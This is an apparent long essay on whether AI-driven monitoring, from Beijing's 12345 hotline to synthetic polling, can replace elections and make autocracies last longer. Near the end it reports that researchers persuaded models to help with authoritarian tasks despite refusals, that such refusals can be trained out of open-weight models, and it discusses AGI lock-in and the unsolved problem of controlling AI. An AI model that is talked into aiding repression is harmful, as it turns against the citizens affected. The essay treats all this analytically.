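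An operator at the municipal hotline centre logs a caller's complaint and the time. Staff or software then assign it to a district, a neighbourhood or another body, which has to deal with it by a deadline. Afterwards, the city measures the response, resolution and satisfaction rates (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026). In 2022 the city ranked 343 streets and towns twelve times, and China Daily's *Immediate response to complaints* (2023) reports that two streets in one development zone came first nine times. The agency responsible for the scores can affect officials' promotions, which gives neighbourhood officials a strong reason to resolve residents' complaints.

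By 2025 the hotline was receiving 25.8 million requests a year, more than one per resident. *北京 12345 市民服务热线 2025 年度数据分析报告* (Beijing Administration of Government Services and Data Management, 2026), the hotline's annual report, shows that operators answered 64% directly and sent the other 36% to an office for action. The largest category was market regulation, with 4.3 million requests, most of them about online shopping. Another 707,000 were about pay disputes, 276,000 about demolition and relocation, and 84,000 about the water supply. Many callers were therefore angry with a company, and the government could earn their gratitude by taking their side.

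The city also picks recurring problems to work on each year under the name "one topic a month". The 13 topics for 2025 included social insurance for gig workers, water supply in villages and charging points for electric cars. Together they accounted for 823,000 of the complaints the hotline sent out for action. Working by topic gives departments a reason to look for a common cause rather than only placate one caller at a time.

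Callers rarely know which office is responsible for their problem, but a language model can work it out from a rambling description. According to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek*, the north-eastern province of Liaoning connected DeepSeek's model to its 12345 hotline in 2025, and the provincial newspaper claimed that complaints now reached the right department more efficiently. The article also warns that some local governments adopt such tools mainly to be seen using them. In Beijing, software was already assigning some complaints before the recent language models arrived, and city officials credit AI with part of the hotline's improvement.

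Models can also estimate a caller's mood, which hotline staff used to record by hand. Sixth Tone's *Chinese City Records, Analyzes Citizens’ Emotions* reports that one city's hotline classified 81,124 callers as "mild", 5,864 as "gloomy", 4,885 as "irritated" and 541 as "out of control". A supervisor took the large number of mild callers as a sign that residents were satisfied with the hotline, but those callers may just have been polite to the person who answered.

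The hotline collects information about callers as well as their problems. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues found that Beijing's system can draw on other databases to show whether a caller belongs to a "special population", such as people with drug or mental health problems. It also records whether the household complains often. In June 2025 the State Council told hotlines across the country to give early warning of complaints that could become a risk and to stop them from escalating. Officials could follow that instruction by dealing with either the problem or the caller.

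### Raising the score without fixing the pipe

When the reform began, Beijing put the resolution rate at 53%. *Technology-enabled hotline raises citizens' sense of happiness* (Wang, 2024), a *China Daily* article, quotes a city official who said it had risen to 97%. In 2025 the resolution rate was 97.3% and the satisfaction rate was 97.7%. Satisfaction can exceed resolution because some callers will accept a good explanation when their problem isn't solved.

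Some of this improvement is surely real, because the city put a lot of pressure and money behind the hotline. But the same pressure gives officials a reason to inflate the numbers. *隐性考核* (Zhao, 2026), a study of "hidden evaluation" in Chinese townships, describes grassroots officials who have more targets than they can meet and so pretend to have met them. When higher levels of government shortened the official list of targets to relieve them, county departments kept enforcing some of the dropped ones informally. The study is not about the hotline, and nobody outside the city government knows how much of the rise from 53% to 97% comes from this kind of pretence.

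A neighbourhood office could persuade a caller to report the matter closed, or give a family bottled water and mark the complaint about their tap as resolved. If the water is brown again the next week and the family calls back, the office can mark that complaint as resolved too.

An office's score can even fall because it did its job well. Suppose a neighbourhood gets 100 complaints a month. Eighty are easy, such as blocked drains, and the office resolves all of them. The other 20 are hard, such as disputes over land, and it resolves half. Its resolution rate is 90%. If the office then replaces the drains so that they never block again, only the 20 hard complaints remain. Its rate falls to 50% and it drops down the ranking, even though residents are better off.

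People's Daily published a similar criticism in 2026, noting that some places assess whether an office has handled each complaint well but not whether similar complaints have become rarer. It called for measures that reward prevention. Such measures would remove the problem with the drains but create another, because the easiest way to reduce complaints is to discourage people from calling.

### When protest becomes cheap to prevent

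An official who ignores a complaint runs two risks. The residents might protest, and the official's superiors might find out. Let $p$ be the chance of a protest and $L$ what it would cost the official, and let $q$ be the chance that superiors find out and $S$ the punishment. If a repair costs the official $C$ in money and effort, it is worth making when

$$pL + qS > C.$$

Suppose the repair costs 10, and a protest or a punishment would each cost 40. With a 20% chance of protest and a 10% chance that superiors find out, ignoring the brown water has an expected cost of 8 + 4 = 12, so the official makes the repair. If the local police then acquire software that identifies likely organisers, and the chance of protest falls to 5%, the expected cost drops to 2 + 4 = 6, so the official does not make the repair.

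Better monitoring may not produce better government, mainly because officials respond partly out of fear of protest and exposure. Monitoring can protect them from both, leaving them less reason to act on complaints they hear as clearly as before. Xu found that Chinese counties with digital surveillance provided fewer public goods, as one would expect if this were happening.

Monitoring can also make local officials more responsive if their superiors receive the data. Suppose the chance of protest is still only 5%, but a city hotline raises the chance that superiors find out from 10% to 30%. The expected penalty for ignoring the problem is now 2 + 12 = 14, so the official repairs the pipe even though protest is unlikely. A hotline that reports to the city exposes neglect that local officials could hide with software they controlled.

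But the superiors' willingness to punish may depend on the threat of protest. If they wanted local problems fixed mainly to prevent unrest, and surveillance now prevents it, they may punish officials less severely. If the punishment falls from 40 to 20, the total is 2 + 6 = 8, and the official again does nothing. Whether pressure from superiors can replace pressure from the public therefore depends on what else the rulers want.

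The existing studies cannot settle this question. The experiments with letters date from 2012 to 2014, before most local governments had today's surveillance tools. A letter writer who hinted at collective action with his neighbours today might get a quicker reply, or he might get a visit from the police. The more recent pollution experiment shows that publicity still got regulators to act in 2020, but its volunteers complained in a way that the central government had officially encouraged.

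### Is pressure from above enough?

Rulers have several reasons to solve people's problems even if they feel safe from protest. The most convincing is that they want to control their own officials. A central government cannot inspect every town, and the inspectors it does send may make only cursory checks. *基层政府回应性治理效能提升逻辑与机制* (Tian and Yan, 2026), a case study of the 12345 hotline, argues that governments use callers' satisfaction to make up for this. A ruler who suspects that a mayor is lazy or corrupt would want to hear from residents even if they were peaceful. In the county experiment, threatening to tell superiors worked about as well as hinting at collective action.

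Governments can also earn loyalty by responding well to citizens. Chen and colleagues cite research from rural China in which people who received a positive response became more supportive of the regime. They also cite a 2013 survey in 29 provincial capitals, where about one in ten people had made a complaint or suggestion to the local government, and 55% of those said they had received help. A ruler might reasonably find it cheaper to help people than to police those who hate the government.

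Economic growth is a less reliable motive. A government that depends on taxes benefits when workers get paid and shops are honest, which may be one reason Beijing puts so much effort into consumer disputes. But growth can also be a reason to ignore people. Buntaine and colleagues think regulators had tolerated so much pollution for the sake of growth.

Appointed officials with demanding bosses can apparently serve citizens better than elected officials do. *Direct Election, Bureaucratic Appointment and Local Government Responsiveness in Taiwan* compares elected and appointed local officials in a democracy. The elected ones were less likely to answer citizens' requests, and their answers were shorter and worse. Local elections in Taiwan still depend heavily on personal ties, so a well-written reply to a stranger may win few votes.

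Beijing's hotline is the strongest evidence that pressure from above can be enough to get everyday problems fixed. Even if the official success rate is inflated, the city answers millions of people a year without facing an election, and most of those people make no threats. Other cities may not match it. Beijing is the capital, and its party secretary at the time, Cai Qi, supported the reform. He has since become one of the most powerful politicians in China. A hotline in a poor city with a less interested leader would have less money and authority.

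Pressure from above also falls only on lower-level officials. The city can punish a neighbourhood office for failing to repair a lift, but residents cannot punish the city for choosing the wrong priorities. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues describe a system in which frontline officials carry more and more responsibility while the central government remains unaccountable. During the COVID lockdowns, a local official could send food to a hungry family, but calls about food could not lower the ranking of the leaders who had ordered the lockdown.

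### Which demands are met

People are most likely to get what they want when they ask officials to apply a rule that Beijing has already made. Dibao is a national programme, and the plants in the pollution experiment were breaking national limits. A complaint about either helps the central government enforce its own policy. Requests for services also do fairly well, especially if one office can deal with them and they embarrass nobody important. Jiang and colleagues show that many individual complaints can together change a city's priorities, at least when they are about money.

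Complaints about those in power are rarer and riskier. Jiang and colleagues estimate that only 2.4% of petitions on the message board concerned corruption, compared with 21% about property. A staff member told them that the site published almost everything but blocked explicit criticism of top leaders. Operators of Beijing's hotline can mark a complaint against a local official as confidential, because the official might retaliate, but the hotline has no category for requests to replace the party secretary.

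The evidence on demands for rights comes from individual cases, because researchers could not reasonably send county governments large numbers of letters asking for free elections. Chen and colleagues requested only a personal benefit, partly for ethical reasons. High reply rates in such experiments therefore do not show how officials would treat a request for an independent union or a fair trial.

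Organised groups often get part of what they ask for, but the state may punish them for organising. Li Maizi's toilet campaigners, the Henan bank depositors and the COVID protesters of 2022 all won something, but some people in each group faced detention, beatings or pressure from the police. In each case officials could treat the grievance as a problem to solve while refusing to accept that citizens have a right to organise around it.

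## What do elections do that measurement cannot?

Someone who votes every four years for 60 years takes part in 15 elections. If each ballot lists five parties, one vote carries about 2.3 bits of information and a lifetime of voting about 35 bits. That is just enough to store a four-letter word on a computer, and less than a caller to Beijing's hotline provides by spelling out an address.

A vote also hides people's disagreements with their own party. Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, collected people's views on policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of the answers predicted the others better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always support their own candidate's proposals.

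### The case for replacing votes

The Chinese government argues that its system listens to people all year round. The State Council Information Office's December 2021 white paper, "China: Democracy That Works", describes the country as a "whole-process people's democracy". According to a summary by the Henan provincial government (2021), such a democracy gives weight to results as well as process, and combines direct with indirect democracy. The State Council also argues that a country is not truly democratic if its people wake up to vote and then go dormant until the next election. On this view, hotlines, message boards and consultations on draft laws are a large part of democracy.

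In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel A. Bell defends the way China chooses its leaders. He argues that a large country should select its top leaders for ability, based on examinations and their record in lower posts, and keep elections for the local level. His reasons are that voters often know little about policy and can neglect people who have no vote, such as foreigners and future generations. Sentiment monitoring would suit such a meritocracy because it would give those who decide promotions a fuller record of how each official had governed.

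César Hidalgo, one of the researchers behind the Brazilian study, proposes keeping voting but letting software do much of it. His project *Augmented Democracy* is based on the "digital twin", a virtual representation of a person that can inform their decisions or make decisions for them. Citizens could then take part directly in far more decisions than they have time to study.

Hidalgo's proposal would let each citizen choose and control their own agent, much as a shareholder appoints a proxy to vote at a company meeting. People under sentiment monitoring, by contrast, never agreed to let software represent them and have no way to dismiss it.

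### Taking turns

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski makes a modest case for elections. He treats democracy as just a system in which competitive elections select the rulers, and he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that its merit is to let citizens get rid of a government without bloodshed.

Przeworski argues that even a coin toss can keep the peace in place of an election. If the coin comes up heads, the government stays, and if it comes up tails, the other side takes over. The toss is useless as a feedback system because it carries no information about what anyone wants and gives rulers no reason to govern well.

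Suppose two parties divide 100 in every term of office, with 70 for the winner and 30 for the loser. Let $\ell$ be what the losing side gets now, $v$ what it expects in each later term, and $\delta$ how much each term counts compared with the one before. Accepting defeat is then worth

$$\ell + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,v.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.8 and the coin is fair, the losers expect 50 in each later term, so accepting defeat is worth 30 + 4 × 50 = 230. If the government never leaves, they expect 30 every term, and accepting defeat is worth 150. If a rebellion would be worth 200 to them after subtracting their losses from fighting, they accept defeat in the first case and rebel in the second. The winners have a similar reason to toss the coin again, since the losers may fight if the winners refuse.

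A ruler with excellent monitoring might learn that rebellion is worth 200 to his rivals. He could then promise them 45 in every term, which is worth 225, and abolish the coin toss. Przeworski answers that no contract can cover every situation. The ruler would decide whatever the contract left open, and could use that power to weaken his rivals until they could no longer enforce the rest of it. Monitoring helps the ruler calculate the right offer, but the same data would help him find and weaken his rivals, which gives them less reason to believe his promise.

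China's constitution once contained a modest promise of this kind, a two-term limit for presidents. The legislature abolished the limit in 2018, during Xi Jinping's first term.

Przeworski thinks voting works better than a coin toss because it shows both sides roughly who would fight, and against what. The losers can see that they would probably lose a war, and the winners can see how much resistance they would meet if they took too much. He notes that dictatorships need secret police to find this out. Software could gather some of this information, but a ruler who keeps the results secret gives his rivals no reason to be patient.

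Elections do not always keep the peace. Przeworski (2024), in *Democracy*, counts 555 elections and 320 coups that transferred power after the Second World War. His 1999 figures suggest that a democracy's survival depends heavily on income. Democracies with incomes below $1,000 per person could expect to last about eight years, while none with incomes above $6,055 had ever fallen (both in 1985 dollars). He also concedes that votes no longer indicate who would win a war once professionals with advanced weapons do the fighting.

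### Who gave permission?

Governments tax people and imprison some of them. Przeworski argues that counting votes authorises this coercion, and that good reasons alone cannot. When people still disagree after the debate ends, some of them will have to act against their own judgment.

Suppose two cities want to charge drivers for entering the centre. In one, software predicts that 62% of residents would support the charge, and the mayor introduces it. In the other, residents vote and 62% support it. The charge is the same and equally popular in both cities, but the residents who voted could have rejected it, even if the mayor expected them to support it. In the city that relied on software, residents who think the prediction is wrong have no way to overrule it.

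We can't say that all the voters consented, since 38% of those who voted said no and others stayed at home. Przeworski is not persuaded that taking part in a decision gives people a duty to obey it, and he knew of no evidence that it makes them more obedient. But residents share the use of a procedure that can stop a policy or end a government. Similarly, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, he counts a regime as democratic only if people are free to choose and remove governments.

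Bell acknowledges the problem and suggests that China could hold a referendum on whether to keep its meritocracy, which would require at least one vote. Whether that would be enough depends on whether people could later reverse the decision.

Voting agents raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* includes the objection that once developers have built a digital twin from someone's personal data or a single survey, that person has no further say in how it represents them. Hidalgo could answer that owners should be able to inspect and overrule their agents. Owners probably would do this on a few subjects they cared about, but someone whose agent votes on 500 measures a year will not check them all.

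The unchecked votes would matter if the agents shared a bias. Suppose 48% of citizens support a measure and 52% oppose it. If every agent has a 5% chance of voting the wrong way, about 48% of votes will favour the measure and it will still fail. But if all the agents run on a model that misreads 10% of opponents and only 2% of supporters, about 52% of votes will favour the measure and it will pass, even though most citizens oppose it and each of them authorised an agent.

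### Opinions that do not exist yet

Software can look for people's opinions about brown tap water because they already have them, but on many other subjects people form their opinions during public debate. Someone who hears that the government may raise the retirement age from 65 to 67 might object immediately. Three months later, after an election campaign in which one party explained what this would save and another proposed exempting manual workers, the same person might want the exemption. Data from before the campaign could not have contained that preference, because nobody had yet proposed the exemption.

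A good enough model might predict the outcome of a debate, but it would have to predict who would take part, what they would propose and which arguments would persuade people. In an autocracy, it would also have to predict a debate that the government does not allow. A ruler can measure how people feel about his government, but if nobody may campaign for an alternative, people have no real opinion of it for him to measure. He might be popular mainly because people cannot picture anyone else in the job.

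This argument depends on the quality of the debate. Przeworski calls deliberation a two-edged sword because it can harden the views of people who disagree. AI could also make debate worse. David Altman, whom the Journal of Democracy quotes in *AI's Democracy Dilemma*, fears that synthetic persuasion will flood public discussion and leave politics "more plebiscitary than deliberative, more efficient than legitimate". If a campaign consisted mostly of machine-written lies, what people thought before it might be a better guide to their interests than what they thought afterward.

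### Three groups and one budget

Suppose a government knows exactly what everyone wants. A city has money for one project, and its residents fall into three groups.

| Group | Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old town | 40% | Water mains | Clinic | Bus line |
| Suburbs | 35% | Clinic | Bus line | Water mains |
| Riverside | 25% | Bus line | Water mains | Clinic |

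A 65% majority, made up of the old town and Riverside, prefers the water mains to the clinic. A 75% majority, made up of the old town and the suburbs, prefers the clinic to the bus line. A 60% majority, made up of the suburbs and Riverside, prefers the bus line to the water mains. So whichever project the city builds, most residents would have preferred another one. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the 18th century.

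If the city counts only first choices, the water mains win with 40%. If it gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the clinic wins with 110 points for every 100 residents, against 105 for the water mains and 85 for the bus line. If it compares the water mains with the clinic and then compares the winner with the bus line, the bus line wins. All three methods are reasonable, and they use the same perfect data.

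Measuring how strongly people feel would help, but not enough. If the clinic would save two lives a year and the bus line would save 50,000 people ten minutes a day, somebody has to decide how many minutes are worth a life. The city could ask residents that too, but they would disagree, so it would again need a rule for combining their answers.

The advantage of an election is that the rule is public before anyone knows who will win. An official who chooses a formula after seeing the data could build any of the three projects and truthfully claim the public had wanted it. Elections don't eliminate the cycle, since the result of a vote also depends on the rule. Cycles seem to be uncommon in real elections, but different rules can pick different winners even without one.

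### When China's villages held elections

China has tried both elections and supervision to control the same village officials. In the 1980s, about 700,000 village governments served nearly a billion people. Villagers complained that their officials neglected roads and irrigation and made money by leasing out village land, and Beijing lacked the staff to check. Peng Zhen, a senior legislator, said in 1987 that the leadership could not supervise village officials "even if we had 48 hours a day".

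The government let villagers do it instead. A 1987 law provided for elected village committees, and by the late 1990s almost every village had voted for its chairman, though the party still appointed a secretary to each village. *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues, 2021) uses records from 217 villages to compare villages that had held their first election with those that had not yet. Within a province, the timing of the first election had no visible connection with a village's income, size or earlier policies, so the comparison is fairly convincing.

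| Policy | Change after the first election | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods paid for by villagers | +166,040 yuan a year | 94,600 yuan a year |
| Village land leased to companies | −4.1 hectares | 7.4 hectares |
| Exemptions from the One Child Policy | about +0.1 a year | about 0.5 a year |
| Chance that the state expropriates land in a given year | −1.3 percentage points | 2% |

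The increase in spending is larger than the average because villages had spent almost nothing before they held elections. The two results about land are less certain because they narrowly miss statistical significance, even at a lenient threshold. Money from higher levels of government did not change, which suggests that the counties were not simply giving more money to villages that voted.

Beijing could tell without sentiment monitoring that villagers hated the One Child Policy. Once village chairmen had to win elections, they granted more exemptions to please the villagers who wanted them. Elections brought the central government better roads and ditches, but they also made officials less willing to enforce its orders.

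From the early 2000s, as China grew richer, the government took back much of the power it had given away. A 2003 reform banned the fees that villages had used to pay for public works. Many counties began to require villages to get permission before spending money, and sent officials to spend a day or two a week in the villages. Village elections continued, but the elected chairmen had less autonomy. They lost it faster where county revenue grew faster, though this effect was weaker in remote villages, which are harder to supervise.

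This pattern fits the view of Martinez-Bravo and colleagues that autocrats use local elections when they cannot monitor their officials and weaken those elections when they can. They think information technology has probably made monitoring cheaper. AI would make it even cheaper and might extend it to the remote villages.

Supervision may have helped villagers in some ways. In the decade to 2011, central spending on rural schools rose more than sevenfold. The study does not establish whether public services got better or worse as chairmen lost power. But villagers lost some of their ability to obstruct a policy they disliked, and better-informed county officials had no reason to give it back. These elections were also already very limited, since they had no competing parties and nobody could vote out the party secretary.

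### Mayors who can run again

Brazil offers a cleaner test of what the prospect of an election adds to monitoring. Its mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, so only first-term mayors can run for reelection. The federal government audited the accounts of towns chosen by lottery. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, reports that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% fewer resources than those who could not.

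The lottery did not depend on which term a mayor was in. If being watched were all that mattered, first-term and second-term mayors should have behaved alike. Second-term mayors have had longer to learn how to steal, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap persisted in comparisons meant to rule this out.

Elections made less difference where courts were more likely to punish corruption, so other kinds of punishment can partly replace elections. Mayors in an autocracy might behave well if they feared prosecutors enough. But prosecutors, like Beijing's hotline rankings, pressure only officials below the top leaders.

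### Polls without people

Elected governments measure opinion too, mostly with polls. Polling has become harder because fewer people respond, and many small towns cannot afford it. Some researchers therefore use silicon sampling, in which they ask a language model to answer as if it were a particular kind of person, such as a 54-year-old conservative woman in Ohio, and repeat this for hundreds of descriptions. A simulated respondent based on one real person's earlier answers is another kind of digital twin.

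Such simulations can look accurate because the election results were already in the model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a fairer test, using 14 American races that had not happened yet. Five weeks before the election, Verasight, a polling company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6-sol 1,000 descriptions of voters in each state. The simulated votes had a typical error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties and predicted nine of the 14 winners. Averages of real polls from the same day had a typical error of 6.4 points and predicted ten.

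That gap is small for a method that interviewed nobody, but 14 races are not many. Verasight also sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in the result. Elections may also be the easiest thing to simulate, because people write so much about the parties. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports simulated results within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but errors of up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models did not fix those errors. Simulation therefore does worst on obscure questions that no pollster has asked, where officials would most like to use it.

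*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, also reports that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) explains that Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Verasight's simulated voters, by contrast, made these differences look too small. An official could not correct for such errors without knowing whether a simulation had overstated or understated the differences.

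The problem also occurs outside the United States. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. A government that relied on these simulations would understand the majority better than the minority.

Simulations have done better at more modest tasks. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, built a digital twin of each of 1,271 people who had taken a 2025 Baltimore-area survey. They then registered predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them. The predictions ranked the questions by average answer in roughly the right order (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect). They were also very good at identifying questions that city and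 county residents would answer differently.

Some predictions were far off. The twins predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5% had. Their answers also varied less than real people's, which matters in politics because the results can miss a small group with unusual needs. The model, GPT-4.1, was more than a year old, and a newer one might do better.

The way researchers question a model also affects its accuracy. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared simulating one person at a time with asking a model directly what share of a group would choose each answer. Asking directly was cheaper, gave a more accurate estimate of the average answer in 73% of cases, and came much closer to the real spread of opinion. They tested only a small model, and it may have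 seen some of the results in training because the survey data were from 2022.

### When voters can still object

An elected government that uses these tools gets cheap but unreliable advice. Suppose a city council wants to close a library and a simulation predicts that 70% of residents would not mind. Daily library users can fill the council chamber in protest, and a newspaper can pay for a real poll. If the simulation was wrong, the councillors may lose their seats. These pressures give the council a reason to check the simulation before relying on it, though they don't make it more accurate.

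The tools could still weaken democracy if officials used them to avoid people. A mayor might cancel a public meeting, claiming to have already consulted everybody through the software. According to eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government*, legitimacy often comes from giving a voice to those most affected by a policy. Similarly, the Pew Research Center expects that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but in its own work it regards asking real people as a core part of polling.

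In practice, simulations also need election results, both to adjust their simulated voters and to test their forecasts. Verasight adjusted its simulated electorate to match the results of the 2024 election and Pew's figures on party identification. After Americans voted in November 2026, it learned how wrong the forecasts were. A government that abolished competitive elections would lose both the data for that adjustment and the means of testing the forecasts.

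## Would more capable AI make autocracies last longer?

A ruler who misjudges public opinion can still stay in power for decades if soldiers obey orders and money keeps coming in. So predictions that AI will make dictatorships last tend to involve more than monitoring.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay that Fortune (2026) put at 20,000 words. Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might use powerful AI to repress people in ways that would be extremely hard to reform or overthrow. In a later essay, Amodei called such repression "potentially permanent". (The warning also supports policies that would probably help Anthropic, such as denying advanced chips to its Chinese competitors.)

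### The argument step by step

The argument that more capable AI would make autocracies last longer starts with surveillance. Amodei imagines a system that monitors billions of conversations, measures the public mood and finds disloyal groups while they are still small. It might also list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

A ruler also needs somebody to act on that list. In a passage Truex quotes, Amodei writes that today's autocracies depend on humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, while machines would have no such limits.

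Suppose stopping a demonstration takes 20 police units, and each has a 5% chance of refusing to fire. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 36%. If machines that always obey replace 18 of the units, that chance rises to 90%.

Automation has gone furthest in censorship and has begun in police work. Soldiers are the hardest to replace, so regimes still depend on people for the job in which a refusal would hurt them most. Amodei describes armies of fully autonomous drones as a future danger, and in January 2026 the Iranian government still needed men to shoot protesters.

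In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments paid for schools partly to get skilled workers, and in South Korea and Taiwan those schools helped bring about democracy two generations later. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. If AI did most of the work in an economy, any government that could tax it would be in a similar position.

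Suppose half of all workers go on strike. If people's work produces 90% of what the state can tax, the strike cuts its revenue by 45%. If people produce 10% and AI produces the rest, the strike cuts revenue by 5%, and the ruler can wait for the strikers to run out of savings.

This last step is the most speculative, because no country's economy runs mainly on AI yet. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Oil revenue has not kept every ruler in power, and Muammar Gaddafi was overthrown in Libya in 2011 despite having it.

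### From decades to millennia

Some writers think AI could preserve a regime for far longer than any human institution has lasted. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can. A regime's goals normally change when a new ruler takes over, but an AGI's goals are stored as digital data, and many copies could check each other for errors to keep those goals from changing. If such systems also ran the government and the army, and no outside power could defeat them, the regime could in principle pursue the same goals for millions of years.

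Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar mechanism, in which decision-makers write a constitution, train an AGI with the goal of enforcing it, and give the AGI the power to do so. The author is "not very confident" that such events will occur. Finnveden and colleagues likewise argue that lock-in would be technically feasible, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will happen.

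In a 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter on totalitarianism, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long, and asked whether this was inherent or just luck. He thought their longevity depended mainly on succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China let people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Rulers could try to raise heirs who would never reform, but the heirs would see that freer countries were doing better. Caplan therefore worried most about technology that solves the problem of succession, and about a world government, which would have no freer rivals for heirs to compare it with.

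On Econlib in 2008, Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He made that guess long before today's AI, and it concerns the whole world. A single country's regime could become much more durable and still fall far short of that scenario.

We can use a regime's yearly risk of collapse to estimate how much it would have to change to last that long. If the risk is $h$ every year, the regime will last $1/h$ years on average. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that the average autocracy had a yearly risk of about 3.7% from 2001 to 2017. Protests brought down 23% of the regimes that fell in those years, and elections brought down about as many. The table combines these figures with the rough estimate that better knowledge of the public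 mood could have prevented at most a fifth of past collapses.

| What the ruler prevents | Yearly risk of collapse | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% | 27 years |
| One collapse in five, through better information | 3.0% | 34 years |
| Every collapse through protest or election | 2.0% | 50 years |
| Enough for an even chance of lasting 1,000 years | 0.07% | 1,400 years |

Better information adds about seven years. Ending all successful protests and all election defeats nearly doubles the regime's life, but a thousand-year regime would have to reduce its total risk about fiftyfold. It would need to be almost immune to coups, lost wars and bad heirs as well. (Risks differ between regimes, and China's is presumably well below the average.)

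### Does the argument need monitoring?

If the other two steps hold, a ruler could stay in office without knowing much about public opinion. With an army of obedient machines and an income that does not depend on the population, he could keep power even if nearly everyone hated him. He would need to know where a crowd was forming, which he can learn from cameras, but not what share of the country sympathised with it.

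Monitoring is much less powerful without the other steps. East Germany's secret police knew a lot about the 1989 protests, but the leadership lacked money and the will to shoot protesters.

Monitoring makes the other steps of repression easier. A ruler who arrests a few organisers early may never have to find out whether the army would fire on protesters. Dragu and Lupu (2022), in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, describe a game-theoretic model in which each side anticipates how the other will use new technology. In the model, governments put more effort into stopping opposition groups from forming as technology improves. Dragu and Lupu point to Egypt, which had seen nothing like the Arab Spring in the ten years since, and suggest that violent abuses may have declined worldwide partly because governments now prevent the mass protests that lead to them. If they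 are right, a country may have few massacres because its government is unusually effective at repression.

The ruler would also need to watch the people who control the machines. A plotter in a human army has to persuade or deceive many officers, but a few people with the right passwords might be able to take over an automated one. The ruler could require several people to approve every order, but then any of them could block an order he needed urgently. So in a fully automated autocracy, knowing what a few hundred insiders privately think might matter more to the ruler than knowing what a billion citizens think.

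Amodei proposes banning the use of autonomous weapons inside the United States and giving courts and legislatures oversight of them, perhaps through a legal panel with an off switch. These safeguards could stop an elected leader from seizing power. An established autocrat would have no reason to accept them, because he already controls the courts.

### Would the machines obey?

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Secret police can't threaten an AI agent's family, as they can a general's, or frighten it into a confession, and the agent can't feel patriotism or gratitude to the party. If these systems proved impossible to align with a regime's values, the ruler would have replaced subordinates he understood with ones he had no way to punish or inspire.

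This is a serious objection to the idea of a perfectly obedient army, but a ruler does not need to threaten a machine that already does what he wants. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI officials would not build their own power bases or challenge authority, but only "if successfully controlled". Finnveden and colleagues also assume that people can give an AGI the goals they intend. The argument for permanent dictatorship therefore depends on controlling AI reliably, a technical problem that nobody has fully solved. Failure to solve it would endanger everyone, including the dictator.

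AI systems might also refuse orders because their developers trained them to. The political scientist Andy Hall tested this by asking models to help with authoritarian tasks. According to Truex, he found that people could eventually persuade the models to help. A government could also train the refusals out of an open-weight model, which for now is probably easier than overcoming a soldier's moral objections.

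### Could AI help citizens more?

"AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism", a 2026 essay in *The Wall Street Journal*, took the opposite view to Amodei's. In Truex's summary of the optimistic case, tools such as Claude and ChatGPT may empower citizens because they are hard to censor.

Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, whom Truex interviewed about both essays, expect neither governments nor the people they watch to have a built-in advantage. Roberts said people had made the same argument about social media, which turned out to help both protesters and police. When a government finds a new way to watch people, they find a way around it, and the government then has to watch more. Pan added that AI makes sorting information easier but also creates far more of it, so a government's net gain is unclear.

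Recent experience with censorship supports the pessimists. China can block ChatGPT and require its own companies to censor their models, and most people will use whatever is easiest. Roberts compared this to the era when a few television channels supplied everyone's news. Chatbots are easier to control than millions of people's posts, at least while a handful of companies provide them.

The optimists have a better case where people run models themselves. Users can remove some of the political restrictions from China's open-weight models. Roberts suggested that AI could do some of the work of the civil society groups China has crushed, such as searching government documents for evidence of corruption to use in court. A villager with a laptop could then do research that once took an organisation, the kind of target the police look for. But the villager would still need a judge willing to rule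 against the local government.

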